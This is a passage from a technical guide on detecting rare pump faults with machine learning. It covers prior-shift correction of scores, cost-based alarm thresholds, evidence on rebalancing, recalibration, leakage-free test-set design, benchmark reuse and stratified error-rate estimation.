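The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, is how much more often a faulty pump produces such a record than a healthy one. The second is the prior odds, the odds of a fault before anyone looks at the record. If faulty records look the same in training as in production, and healthy ones do too, the likelihood ratio is the same in both. Dividing the equation for production by the equation for training cancels it and leaves

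production odds = model odds × (production prior odds / training prior odds)

With half-and-half training, the training prior odds are 1. The production prior odds for fault A are 1/9,999, so a score of 0.99 becomes odds of 99/9,999, or a probability of about 1%. The result depends heavily on the training mixture:

| Share of faults in training | Fault A: corrected probability for a score of 0.99 | Fault B: corrected probability for a score of 0.99 |
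|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 20% | 3.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 49.5% | 0.5% |

The correction uses the effective share of faults in training, after any resampling and loss weighting. If faults make up 0.1% of the collected data but carry a third of the total weight, the training prior odds of a fault are 1 to 2.

The method is older than most machine learning. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, trace it to epidemiology and econometrics in the 1970s and apply it to wars. Their data covered 303,814 pairs of countries, each in a particular year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They advised researchers to collect all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which could save up to 99% of the variable cost of collecting data, and then to correct the model. In logistic regression, the correction means subtracting one number from the model's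 constant term:

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (y/(1 − y))]

Here τ is the share of events in the population and y is their share in the sample. For fault A with half-and-half training data, the correction is 9.21. This is the same correction as above, in logarithms.

King and Zeng also warn of the opposite error, that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events when it has few examples of them. Their rough formula for a simple case implies that a model fitted to three faults and very many healthy records would put the odds about 15% too low. This error is tiny compared with the factor of 9,999 from the training mixture.

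For several classes, the team multiplies each class's score by its production share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a detector trained on equal shares of three classes gives a record scores of 0.01 for healthy, 0.69 for fault A and 0.30 for fault B. The corrected probabilities are 99.3%, 0.69% and 0.0015%. The correction changes fault A from about twice as likely as fault B to 460 times as likely.

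If nobody knows the production base rate, you can estimate it from unlabelled records. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a method that starts with the training share as its estimate, corrects the scores of all the new records, and takes the average corrected score as the next estimate, repeating these steps until the estimate settles. In one test, a neural network was trained on equal classes and applied to data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7%, and the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. Fault A is so rare that an overestimate of one percentage point would make its estimated base rate about a hundred times too high, so maintenance records are a much safer source.

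### How rarity lowers precision

A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate looks excellent on a balanced test set. These are its average results on a million records:

| Records | Faults in a million records | Faults flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 500,000 | 495,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| Production, fault A | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
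| Production, fault B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a medical model can have a high AUROC and very low precision when the event it predicts is rare.

The pump's specification is much stricter, allowing at most 10 false alarms a month. A detector that met this limit and caught 95% of faults would have a precision of about 90% for fault A. For fault B, it would still raise about 21 false alarms for every cracked cage it caught. Whether that is too many depends on the costs of a false alarm and a seized pump.

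### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that opening a healthy pump costs €500, that catching a fault costs €2,000 for the inspection and a new bearing, and that missing one costs €51,500 in repairs and lost production. If p is the corrected probability of a fault, an alarm is the cheaper choice when

500(1 − p) + 2,000p < 51,500p

which is true when p is above 500/(500 + 49,500), or 1%. In general, the threshold is F/(F + M), where F is the extra cost of a false alarm over leaving a healthy pump alone, and M is the extra cost of missing a fault over catching it. At a threshold of 1%, the team accepts up to 99 false alarms for each additional fault it catches.

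This rule comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), which also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In one published table for bank loans, refusing a bad customer has a cost of 0 and refusing a good one has a cost of 1, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The table counts the lost profit on the good customer as a cost, but its other entries are not measured from the same baseline.

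The threshold can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. Similarly, a pump with no standby should have a lower alarm threshold than one with a standby.

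The team must apply the 1% threshold to corrected probabilities. For fault A after half-and-half training, this threshold corresponds to a raw score of 0.9902. Applied to raw scores instead, a 1% threshold would raise an alarm at a true probability of about 1 in a million, and the crew would open pumps a hundred times less likely to be faulty than average. The common default of 0.5 is also a poor choice here. After half-and-half training, it corresponds to a true probability of 1 in 10,000, which makes sense only if a miss costs 9,999 times as much as a false alarm.

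Another way to account for costs is to change the training mixture so that the default threshold of 0.5 gives the right decisions. Elkan derives a formula for this, under which a team with training data at production frequencies would keep one healthy record in 99 to match a 1% threshold. But Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and making decisions from the predicted probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on what the standard methods in the paper learn. Rebalancing also fixes the costs at training time, whereas a threshold can be updated when the price of a bearing changes.

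### Evidence on rebalancing

Since rebalancing distorts the scores, it is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking or makes training practical. Most of the evidence on this comes from medicine. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) includes a case study that used logistic regression to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant. About a fifth of the tumours were. The study trained models on the original data and on versions balanced by undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The average AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all of them. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the models detected only about 30% of malignant tumours. Balancing the data raised the detection rate to around 70%, but so did lowering the threshold to 0.19 with the original data.

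They also ran simulations and measured how far the predicted log odds had to move to be right on average. Bayes' rule predicts this distance for half-and-half training, and the results agree with it closely:

| Share of cases with the event | Shift predicted by Bayes' rule | Median shift in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

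A shift of −4.6 means the predicted odds were about 100 times too high. Adjusting the models' constant term removed almost all of this error.

*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to other algorithms, simulating 18 scenarios with six algorithms. Models trained without rebalancing generally had equal or better calibration than those trained with it. The effect of rebalancing on ranking depended on the algorithm. When 2% of cases had the event, rebalancing improved ranking for support vector machines and random forests but worsened it for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Adjusting the constant term did not always repair the probabilities, because it shifts all the log odds equally and cannot correct scores that are too extreme or too cautious.

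Andersen and colleagues found much the same in ten real clinical datasets. On average, rebalancing lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01 and made the probabilities less accurate. Undersampling did raise the AUROC once, from 0.88 to 0.91, when predicting low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive-care measurements, but it also increased the squared error of the probabilities more than sevenfold.

Some results are more favourable to rebalancing. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets and found that SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies grew from 0.052 to only 0.061 with SMOTE, but to 0.186 with undersampling. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance*, a clinical case study, also reports better overall performance but overestimated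 risks, and argues that such a model can still help separate high-risk from low-risk patients. Many researchers would not notice the distortion, since none of the 71 empirical studies of SMOTE that Intharah and colleagues reviewed reports a measure of calibration.

The correction works well if a team rebalances its data by random resampling. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) applied a correction of this kind to models trained on balanced data. It generally improved calibration without changing how well the models ranked patients.

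This evidence is a good reason not to rebalance by habit, but we can infer little from it about faults as rare as the pump's. The rarest events in these studies made up about 1% of cases, a hundred times the base rate of fault A. The pump team also has no natural mixture to preserve for fault B, because nearly all examples of that fault are staged. The team should therefore choose the training mixture by experiment and correct the scores afterwards.

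### When designed faults are easier than real ones

The correction assumes that the examples within each class look the same in training and production. Saerens and colleagues state this as a condition on sampling, under which whoever builds the training set may choose examples by class but not by what they look like. A team that trains on every real case of fault A and a random sample of healthy production records meets this condition. Staged faults usually don't meet it, as the comparisons of artificial and natural bearing damage showed.

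King and Zeng give a medical example of the same problem. Liver cancer patients from a local hospital differ from a random sample of people without the disease both in having cancer and in having sought care. King and Zeng suggest comparing the patients instead with people who had the same test and turned out to be healthy.

An invented example shows what happens to the probabilities when staged cases of fault A are easier to detect than real ones. The team groups the detector's scores into three bands:

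| Score | Staged faults | Real faults | Healthy records | Corrected probability, based on staged faults | Actual probability in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 45% | 0.01% | 47% | 31% |
| Middle | 8% | 15% | 0.99% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 660 |
| Low | 2% | 40% | 99% | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25,000 |

The correction uses the right base rate, but its probabilities are too high for high scores and about 20 times too low for low ones. No single multiplier can fix both errors. The error at low scores is more serious, because the team would expect to find 2 faults a month among them when there are 40.

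The correction can also fail if the model's scores do not reflect the training mixture. Liu applied it to gradient boosting models trained with SMOTE, and the average calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suspects that SMOTE's interpolated examples change what the scarce class looks like. Another possible reason is that SMOTE had barely raised the scores, so the full correction pushed them too low. Before correcting the scores, the team should check that they match the observed frequencies on held-out records mixed in the training proportions.

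### Recalibrating on production records

The remedy for both failures is to compare the scores with what actually happened in production. The team takes a random sample of labelled production records that it did not use for training, and fits a function that converts scores into observed frequencies. Three functions are common:

- Adjusting the constant moves all the log odds by the same amount. It corrects a wrong base rate but not the errors in the table above.
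- Platt scaling also stretches or compresses the log odds, so it can lower high probabilities while raising low ones.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps of any shape. It is the most flexible of the three and generally needs the most data.

In Liu's experiments, Platt scaling reduced the average calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. However, the AUROC with Platt scaling was 0.848, so SMOTE's ranking advantage had disappeared. Platt scaling does not reorder records, so the loss must come from other parts of the procedure, such as setting aside 30% of the training data for calibration. The pump team can largely avoid setting aside training data by calibrating on new production records.

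The number of real faults limits how accurate the correction can be. A month of production contains about 100 cases of fault A, enough to estimate a constant adjustment to the odds to within about 20% at best. Fault B has only three real cases, so the same estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and three cases are too few to fit a curve. The curve for fault A may be a rough guide to fault B's if technicians staged both faults in the same way.

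For fault B, it is safer to treat the score as a ranking and set the threshold from healthy records, which are plentiful in production. The team sorts the scores from a typical month and places the threshold just above the eleventh-highest healthy score, which would have allowed 10 false alarms that month. Several months of records would give a steadier threshold. This method controls false alarms without assuming what a real cracked cage looks like, but the share of cracked cages that the detector catches remains uncertain.

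Base rates also change after calibration. If a bad batch of bearings doubles the rate of fault A but the faults look the same as before, the team can double the odds of fault A for every record without retraining the detector. If the new bearings fail in a different way, the team needs new labelled records.

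## Building test sets and keeping them separate from training data

The pump team tests its detector to find mistakes it can fix and to learn how often the detector will be wrong in the plant. In debug testing, which suits the first purpose, the tester chooses inputs that seem likely to cause failures. In operational testing, which suits the second, the tester draws inputs at random, with the frequencies expected in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, compared the two methods by how reliable a program is once developers have fixed every failure the testing exposes.

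### When each kind of testing works better

The model groups failures into failure regions. A failure region is a set of inputs that a single fix corrects, such as all the low-speed recordings in which a detector misses a cracked cage. Region i has a failure rate qᵢ, the chance that an input in use falls into it, and a chance dᵢ that a debug test hits it. A region survives only if all T tests miss it, so the average failure rate after testing and fixing is

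operational testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^T

debug testing: Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^T

In one example, a program has a large region with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones with 0.1% each. The operational tester runs six random tests. The debug tester aims one test at each region, with only a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The outcome depends on how often the other five tests hit the small regions:

| Testing method | Chance of finding any failure | Average failure rate after fixing | Chance of reaching 1% or less |
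|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 9% | 1.44% | 6% |
| Debug, always hits the small regions | 100% | 0.99% | 100% |
| Debug, hits each with 70% probability | 99.8% | 1.14% | 18% |
| Debug, hits each with 50% probability | 97% | 1.24% | 4% |

Debug testing is clearly better if the tester knows exactly where the small regions are. (The published table gives an average of 0.10% for this case, which must be an error, because the large region nearly always remains.) With a 50% chance of hitting each small region, the debug tester almost always finds something to fix and still has the better average. However, the debug tester is less likely than the operational tester to reach 1%.

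Finding many failures can do very little to lower the failure rate. In an invented example, a detector has one region with a failure rate of 1% and 100 regions with a rate of 1 in a million each, and every debug test has a 0.1% chance of hitting any given region. After 500 tests, the debug tester has fixed about 40 regions on average, but has lowered the failure rate only from 1.01% to 0.61%. The operational tester has fixed about one region, almost always the large one, and has lowered the rate to 0.017%. Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare".

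Cracked cages are the opposite case, and appear in only 1 production record in 2 million. A million random production records have a 39% chance of including one and so revealing a detector that misses them all, whereas one staged crack would reveal it.

Averages can also hide how much results vary from one program to another. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, describe two hypothetical methods. One leaves an average failure rate of 1%, but 4% of programs are above 2.5%. The other averages 1.5%, with fewer than 0.1% of programs above 2.5%. A team that must meet a limit of 2.5% might well prefer the method with the worse average. When Pizza and Strigini account for this variation, they find a stronger case for operational testing than earlier studies had made.

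Both papers measure a failure's importance only by how often it occurs. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge that consequences can differ greatly, and suggest applying the results separately to each level of severity. At the costs used earlier to set the alarm threshold, 10 false alarms a month cost €5,000. A cracked cage occurs only once every two months, but missing every one costs an average of about €25,000 a month. The pump team therefore has good reason to test for cracked cages, even though they contribute almost nothing to the overall failure rate.

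Even effective debug testing cannot show how reliable the finished detector is, because the share of tests that fail depends on which inputs the tester chose.

### Four test sets and the decisions they support

The team needs both kinds of testing, and retraining adds a complication. Frankl and colleagues assume that a fix never causes new failures, whereas retraining can change the detector's output on any record. A practical layout has four sets:

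| Test set | Contents for the pump | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Representative production sample | A month of ordinary records | Whether the detector's error rate and false alarms are acceptable in the plant |
| Designed set for each failure mode | For fault B, 59 cracked cages, each run at three speeds | Whether the detector meets its target for that fault, or needs more work |
| Reserve of real rare failures | The three real cases of fault B | Whether to trust the results on staged cases |
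| Regression set | Records that earlier versions got wrong | Whether a new version brings back old mistakes |

The designed sets and the regression set are for debug testing, and the production sample is for operational testing. The reserve connects the two by testing whether a detector that scores well on staged cracks also finds real ones.

A single score for all four sets would support none of these decisions. The production sample has a million records, about 100 of them with fault A, while the staged and real cracks add only 180. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.97% of these records. Using fewer production records does not solve the problem, because the score would still depend on the mix of cracked and healthy records. If a detector catches 90% of staged cracks and is right on 99.9% of healthy records, it scores 98.4% on 177 cracks and 1,000 healthy records,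 but 99.7% if the team adds another 9,000 healthy records.

Averaging the scores for different faults can hide a serious weakness. In *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault diagnosis*, Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise four kinds of bearing fault, and its average AUROC was 0.93. With thresholds that caught 90% of each fault, the network wrongly flagged 7% to 9% of recordings for inner-ring, outer-ring and ball faults, but 46% for cage faults.

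### How designed data leaks into the test set

A test score is also misleading if the training data contain examples closely related to the test cases. This form of leakage is especially likely with designed data, because one piece of work often produces many examples. Kahr and colleagues, for instance, cut 25 simulated runs into 24,000 images, or 960 per run. If someone put a random fifth of those images in a test set, each test image would have about 770 others from the same run in the training set.

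Closely related examples can end up in both the training and test sets when a team records one damaged bearing many times, reruns a simulation with the same random seed and slightly different settings, or fills one prompt template with different names. The model can then predict a test example's label from the bearing, run or template it shares with training examples.

Vieira and colleagues measured how much this matters for bearings. Earlier studies had compared models trained on different splits, so a lower score could have come from having fewer bearings to train on. Vieira and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed and changed only the test set. For the naturally damaged Paderborn bearings, they trained on three of the four operating conditions, 15 of the 20 repeat recordings, and the first 75% of each recording. They could then test the same model on other bearings, or on the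 parts of the data they had held back from the training bearings. The table gives the average AUROC for networks trained on the raw vibration signal from three public collections:

| Test recordings | Ottawa | Paderborn | Case Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other bearings | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Training bearings, different condition or severity | 0.94 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings | – | 0.98 | – |
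| Training bearings, later part of the same recordings | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

On the Paderborn data, a network scored almost perfectly on repeat recordings of bearings from its training data but did little better than guessing on new bearings. The gap remained when the load or speed changed. It was much smaller on the Ottawa data, probably because the researchers had recorded every bearing when healthy and then at two levels of damage, so recognising a bearing did not reveal its label. A team that stages faults can do the same by recording each bearing before damaging it.

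Leakage can also lead a team to choose the wrong model. In a simulation by Vieira and colleagues, each bearing had a recognisable signature as well as signs of its condition, and no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. In tests on the training bearings, scores exceeded that limit and logistic regression ranked highest. On new bearings, a decision tree outperformed logistic regression once there were at least four training bearings.

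Such splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, and one did not report how it split them. None reported splitting by bearing, and all but one reported scores of at least 97%.

Splitting by bearing makes the results much less certain. Over 100 such splits of the Paderborn data, the best method had an average AUROC of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the result depended heavily on which bearings were in the test set. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce the 98.3% accuracy that Lessmeier and colleagues reported for natural damage, although Lessmeier and colleagues had also kept the bearings separate. Vieira and colleagues used somewhat different bearings and algorithms, but the earlier comparison of artificial and natural damage may partly reflect a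 favourable choice of bearings.

### Splitting by the unit that generated the examples

The remedy is to put everything that came from one source unit on the same side of the split:

| Examples | What to keep together |
|---|---|
| Staged faults | All recordings of the same damaged part |
| Simulations | All variants of one scenario or random seed, and all pieces of one run |
| Faults inserted into real recordings | All examples that share a fault or a background |
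| Written or generated text | All versions of one template or starting situation |
| Production records | All records of one event, with later periods reserved for testing |

Examples with inserted faults need extra care because each one combines a fault with a background, and both must be on the same side of the split. Suppose the team combines every fault with every background, then assigns 80% of the faults and 80% of the backgrounds to training. Only 64% of the combinations have both parts assigned to training, and 4% have both assigned to testing. The team must discard the other 32% because they mix training and test material. Dividing the faults and backgrounds first, then combining them within each set, saves the work of building examples that would be discarded.

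The right unit to split by also depends on what will be new when the detector is in use. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, recommend settling that before choosing how to split. If the detector will monitor the same pumps for years, the same pump can supply both earlier training records and later test records. If the detector will be installed in another plant, the team should leave whole pumps out of training, and preferably a whole plant.

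As with production failures, only separate cases count as evidence. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 600 segments of brain recordings came from 30 people, so they count as only 30 cases for a claim about new people. Repeating a bad split does not help, since repeated random splits may give very similar scores only because the same leakage affects each of them.

For production data, the team should train on earlier months and test on later ones. A random split would put neighbouring seconds of the same oil leak from the Porto compressor into both sets and let the model learn from conditions that arose after the test records. A gap between the two periods prevents a slowly developing fault from spanning both.

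The rule of splitting before resampling applies to other processing too. For example, if the team uses the whole collection to calculate averages for scaling, information from the test set gets into training.

### Verification data that developers do not see

Even with a clean split, developers can learn about the test set through its results. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues therefore separates three kinds of data. Developers use development data to train the model and choose its settings, and internal test data to check candidate models. A separate team runs a model on verification data only once the developers consider it ready for release.

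The verification team looks for realistic ways to break the model. Hawkins and colleagues want the team's data hidden from developers because developers can nearly always find a model that handles a known example. If they learn that the detector misses one cracked cage at 1,430 revolutions per minute, they can add similar recordings to the training data until it passes, but it may still miss other cracks at nearby speeds. Under the guidance, the team should keep a log of how it protected the data. The more critical the model, the more independent the verifiers should be, up to having a separate organisation do the work.

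Verification data of this kind concentrate on difficult conditions, so they are mostly useful for debug testing and do not measure the error rate in the plant.

### Zero-failure test sets

*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter acceptance test for systems in which one error is much worse than the other. Its example is software that estimates customers' ages at a shop's self-checkout. The software must flag everyone under 18, while flagging an adult only means that an assistant has to check. The tester sets the age threshold just above the highest estimate for any minor in the test set, so that the system flags all of them. The score is the share of adults who then pass without a check.

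Adding another minor to the set can only make the test harder, whichever algorithm is under test. A regulator can therefore build a series of sets, each containing the previous one, for increasingly strict levels of approval. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two algorithms in this way, with three trained versions of each:

| Minors in the test set | Adults passed by CORAL-CNN | Adults passed by OR-CNN |
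|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40–47% | 51–59% |
| 1,550 | 25–35% | 5–21% |

OR-CNN performed better on the smaller test set and CORAL-CNN performed better on the larger one, possibly because OR-CNN makes more extreme errors that a small test is likely to miss.

The pump team could set the threshold so that the detector flags every staged crack, then count the false alarms in a production month. This requires almost perfect labels. In one collection of photographs of children, the records gave a boy's age as 6, but people guessed 43 on average. That photograph alone would raise the threshold needed to flag every child from 29 to 43. Similarly, a single intact cage labeled "cracked" could force the pump's threshold so low that the detector flags most healthy records.

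Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test may make a system look more reliable than it is. This matters less when the team tests a single detector on independent cases. If the team sets the threshold at the lowest score among 59 cracks, it can still be 95% confident that the detector will catch at least 95% of similar cracks, according to a formula that nuclear engineers also use. The guarantee fails when the team tries many detectors and keeps the best.

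### What happens when a test set is reused

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a detector at a fixed threshold, and each version catches exactly 95% of cracks. Each has about a 5% chance of catching all 59 cracks in the test. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version catches them all. The team might then release that version believing that it had passed a demanding test, when it passed by luck and is no better than the other 19.

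Baygin and colleagues reserve the word "test" for data that play no part in developing the model. Once the team has used scores on a dataset to choose between versions of the model, that dataset has become development data.

Real benchmarks have often held up better than this suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary reuse. When other researchers collected new images for well-known vision tests, models' accuracy changed but their relative progress largely remained. One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements in a single overall score, which reveals little about individual test cases.

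That protection weakens when a test reports many scores. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with a fixed number of scores, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of models tested. Once the number of scores reaches roughly log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. In 95% of trials where the attacker saw task-by-task results for leading entries, its final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new record overall scores. The experiments do not measure how often this happens in ordinary development, but developers have a strong incentive to look for such gains when rankings affect sales.

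This is a problem for the pump team, because separate scores for each fault and speed are more useful than a pooled score but also give developers more to overfit. The team can show developers detailed results on the validation sets and have the verifiers report only whether the detector passed each requirement. When a verification result leads to a change, the verifiers should move those cases to the regression set and stage new ones. Replacing 59 cracked cages takes about 30 working days, but replacing the three real cases takes six months on average, so the team should use the reserve much more sparingly.

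### Production labels that exist only for flagged cases

After release, the detector affects which production records get labels. If the maintenance crew opens only the pumps the detector flags, the team learns about false alarms but not about missed faults. Suppose the detector flags 106 records in a month, and the crew confirms 96 cases of fault A. The detector caught every known case, so its detection rate appears to be 100%. The true rate is 96% if it missed 4 cases and 50% if it missed 96, but the team would have the same labels either way.

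Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks face it too, because they can observe repayment only by people they lend to. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases in which the person deciding has information that the records lack, such as when a technician hears an odd noise. Without further assumptions, the data may then give only a range for a model's performance. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a model retrained only on accepted cases can end up arbitrarily far from the one that full labels would produce.

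Inspecting unflagged pumps at random works badly for rare faults. If the crew checked 1,000 random unflagged records a month and found no fault, there could still be up to 3,000 missed faults among a million records, by the rule of three. The crew can use its time better by mostly checking records that score just below the alarm threshold, as long as it also checks some with lower scores and notes each record's chance of being selected. It can then use those chances to weight the results when estimating the total number of missed faults.

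Other labels do not depend on the detector. Scheduled overhauls show the condition of pumps whether or not the detector flagged them, and a seized pump reveals a fault that the detector missed. The team should trace each of these faults back to the earlier records and correct their labels. It should also wait long enough for slow faults to appear before treating an unflagged record as healthy.

Sometimes nobody can learn the true outcome. After a cardiac arrest, for example, treatment decisions can determine whether doctors see how a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and scores it separately on the other patients against experts' judgements. The pump team could use experts' judgements in the same way when a technician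 replaces a suspect bearing and throws it away before anyone inspects it.

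## Estimating the production error rate from an unbalanced test set

Suppose the pump team tests a detector on 10,000 normal records, 200 cases of fault A and 100 cases of fault B, and the detector makes 34 errors. The pooled error rate is 34/10,300, or 0.33%. Like any pooled score, it depends on the mix of cases the team chose rather than the mix in the plant.

### Weighting each stratum by its production share

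The team can correct for its choice of cases by measuring the error rate in each stratum separately and weighting it by the stratum's share of production:

production error rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃

Here W is a stratum's share of production records and p is its error rate in the test.

| Stratum | Errors in the test | Error rate | Share of production | Contribution to the total | Average errors a year |
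|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 false alarms in 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% | 0.09999% | 12,000 |
| Fault A | 4 misses in 200 | 2% | 0.01% | 0.0002% | 24 |
| Fault B | 20 misses in 100 | 20% | 0.00005% | 0.00001% | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.10%, less than a third of the pooled rate. Faults hardly affect this total, which would still round to 0.10% even if the detector missed every cracked cage. Yet at 12 million records a year, this detector would miss an average of 1.2 of the 6 cages that crack, and each miss could leave the plant without cooling. The team should report missed faults separately, as a yearly number for each type of fault. It should also report false alarms separately, because 12,000 a year is 100 times what the specification allows.

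If the cases in each stratum are a random sample of that stratum, and n is the number of cases tested, the variance of the estimate is

variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + W₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃

The standard error, the square root of the variance, is 0.03 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from the normal records. Because there were only ten false alarms, an exact 95% interval is safer than the usual two standard errors either way. It runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. The interval for fault B's miss rate is 13% to 29%, or 0.8 to 1.8 missed cages a year.

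### Dividing a testing budget between strata

For a fixed total number of tests, the variance is smallest when the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)). This rule, called Neyman allocation, gives more tests to strata that are common or whose results vary a lot.

For the table above, the rule would assign about 5 of the 10,300 tests to fault A and none to fault B. Although this allocation is best for estimating the overall error rate, it is useless for finding out whether the detector misses cracked cages. The team should first set aside the minimum number of cases for each fault, such as the 59 in the specification, and use Neyman allocation only for the remaining tests.

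The rule is more helpful for dividing up the normal records. Suppose 5% of them come from pumps that are starting or stopping, where the false-alarm rate is 1.6%, and the rest come from steady running, where it is 0.02%. The team can afford to check 10,000 records:

| Allocation | Steady running | Starting or stopping | Standard error (percentage points) | False alarms found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
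| Proportional to production | 9,500 | 500 | 0.031 | 10 |
| Neyman | 6,817 | 3,183 | 0.020 | 52 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.021 | 81 |
| Mostly starting or stopping | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.043 | 144 |

A simple random sample would need about 25,000 records to match the precision of Neyman allocation. With Neyman allocation, the team also gets five times as many false alarms to study.

The rule requires the error rates that the test will measure, so the team has to guess them or run a small pilot test first. A rough guess is usually enough, since the equal split is nearly as good as the best one. A very lopsided split is worse than using no strata, though it finds the most false alarms.

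### Drawing individual records with unequal probability

A team can also give every production record its own chance of selection. If it draws n records from a pool of N, and record i has probability πᵢ of selection at each draw, the estimated error rate is

(1/(nN)) × (z₁/π₁ + z₂/π₂ + … + zₙ/πₙ)

where z is 1 if the detector got the record wrong and 0 otherwise. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this estimator in 1943. A record that is ten times as likely as average to be in the sample counts for a tenth as much. On average the two effects cancel, because πᵢ × zᵢ/(Nπᵢ) = zᵢ/N, which is exactly what the record contributes to the true error rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated samples.

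The estimate is unbiased for any choice of sampling probabilities, as long as every record the detector could get wrong has a nonzero chance of being drawn. The estimate is most precise when the team draws records in proportion to their chance of being errors. Teams often approximate that chance as 1 minus the model's confidence in its answer. For the pump detector, this would mean drawing more records with scores near the alarm threshold.

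However, confidence can be a poor guide. In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) found that stratifying by confidence worked very well when a neural network suited its production data but much worse when it did not, which is when a team most needs the test. The researchers instead chose samples whose activity pattern in the network's last hidden layer resembled that of the whole pool, and needed only about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

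Misplaced confidence is especially harmful when the probabilities are very unequal. Suppose one record in 11 looks suspicious, and the team makes each suspicious record 100 times as likely to be drawn as each of the others. Of 1,000 draws, about 909 will be suspicious records, each with a weight of 0.1, and 91 will be others, each with a weight of 10. If reviewers find 40 errors among the suspicious records and one among the others, the estimated error rate is (4 + 10)/1,000, or 1.4%, compared with 0.4% if they had found no errors among the others.

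Drawing half of the sample completely at random largely solves this problem. Each unsuspicious record would then have a weight of 1.8 instead of 10, and the sample would still contain many suspicious records.

### Finding failures and estimating accuracy together

Some researchers try to use the same labels both to find many errors and to estimate the error rate, instead of running separate tests. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) proposed DeepEST, which picks the first input at random. Each later pick has a 20% chance of being random. Otherwise, it is guided by the inputs already chosen and favours inputs that look risky. The estimate corrects for each input's chance of selection, and the random picks prevent any single error from counting as more than about five errors.

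The experiments tested DeepEST on five combinations of networks and image collections, drawing 200 images from 10,000 and repeating each experiment 30 times. On a handwritten-digit network with 98.7% accuracy, the version of DeepEST guided by confidence found an average of 65 of the 132 errors, while random sampling found 3. On the least accurate network, at 70%, it found 131 errors, compared with 57 for random sampling. The paper's summary reports 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing methods find, but for two of the five combinations the advantage was only two- or threefold.

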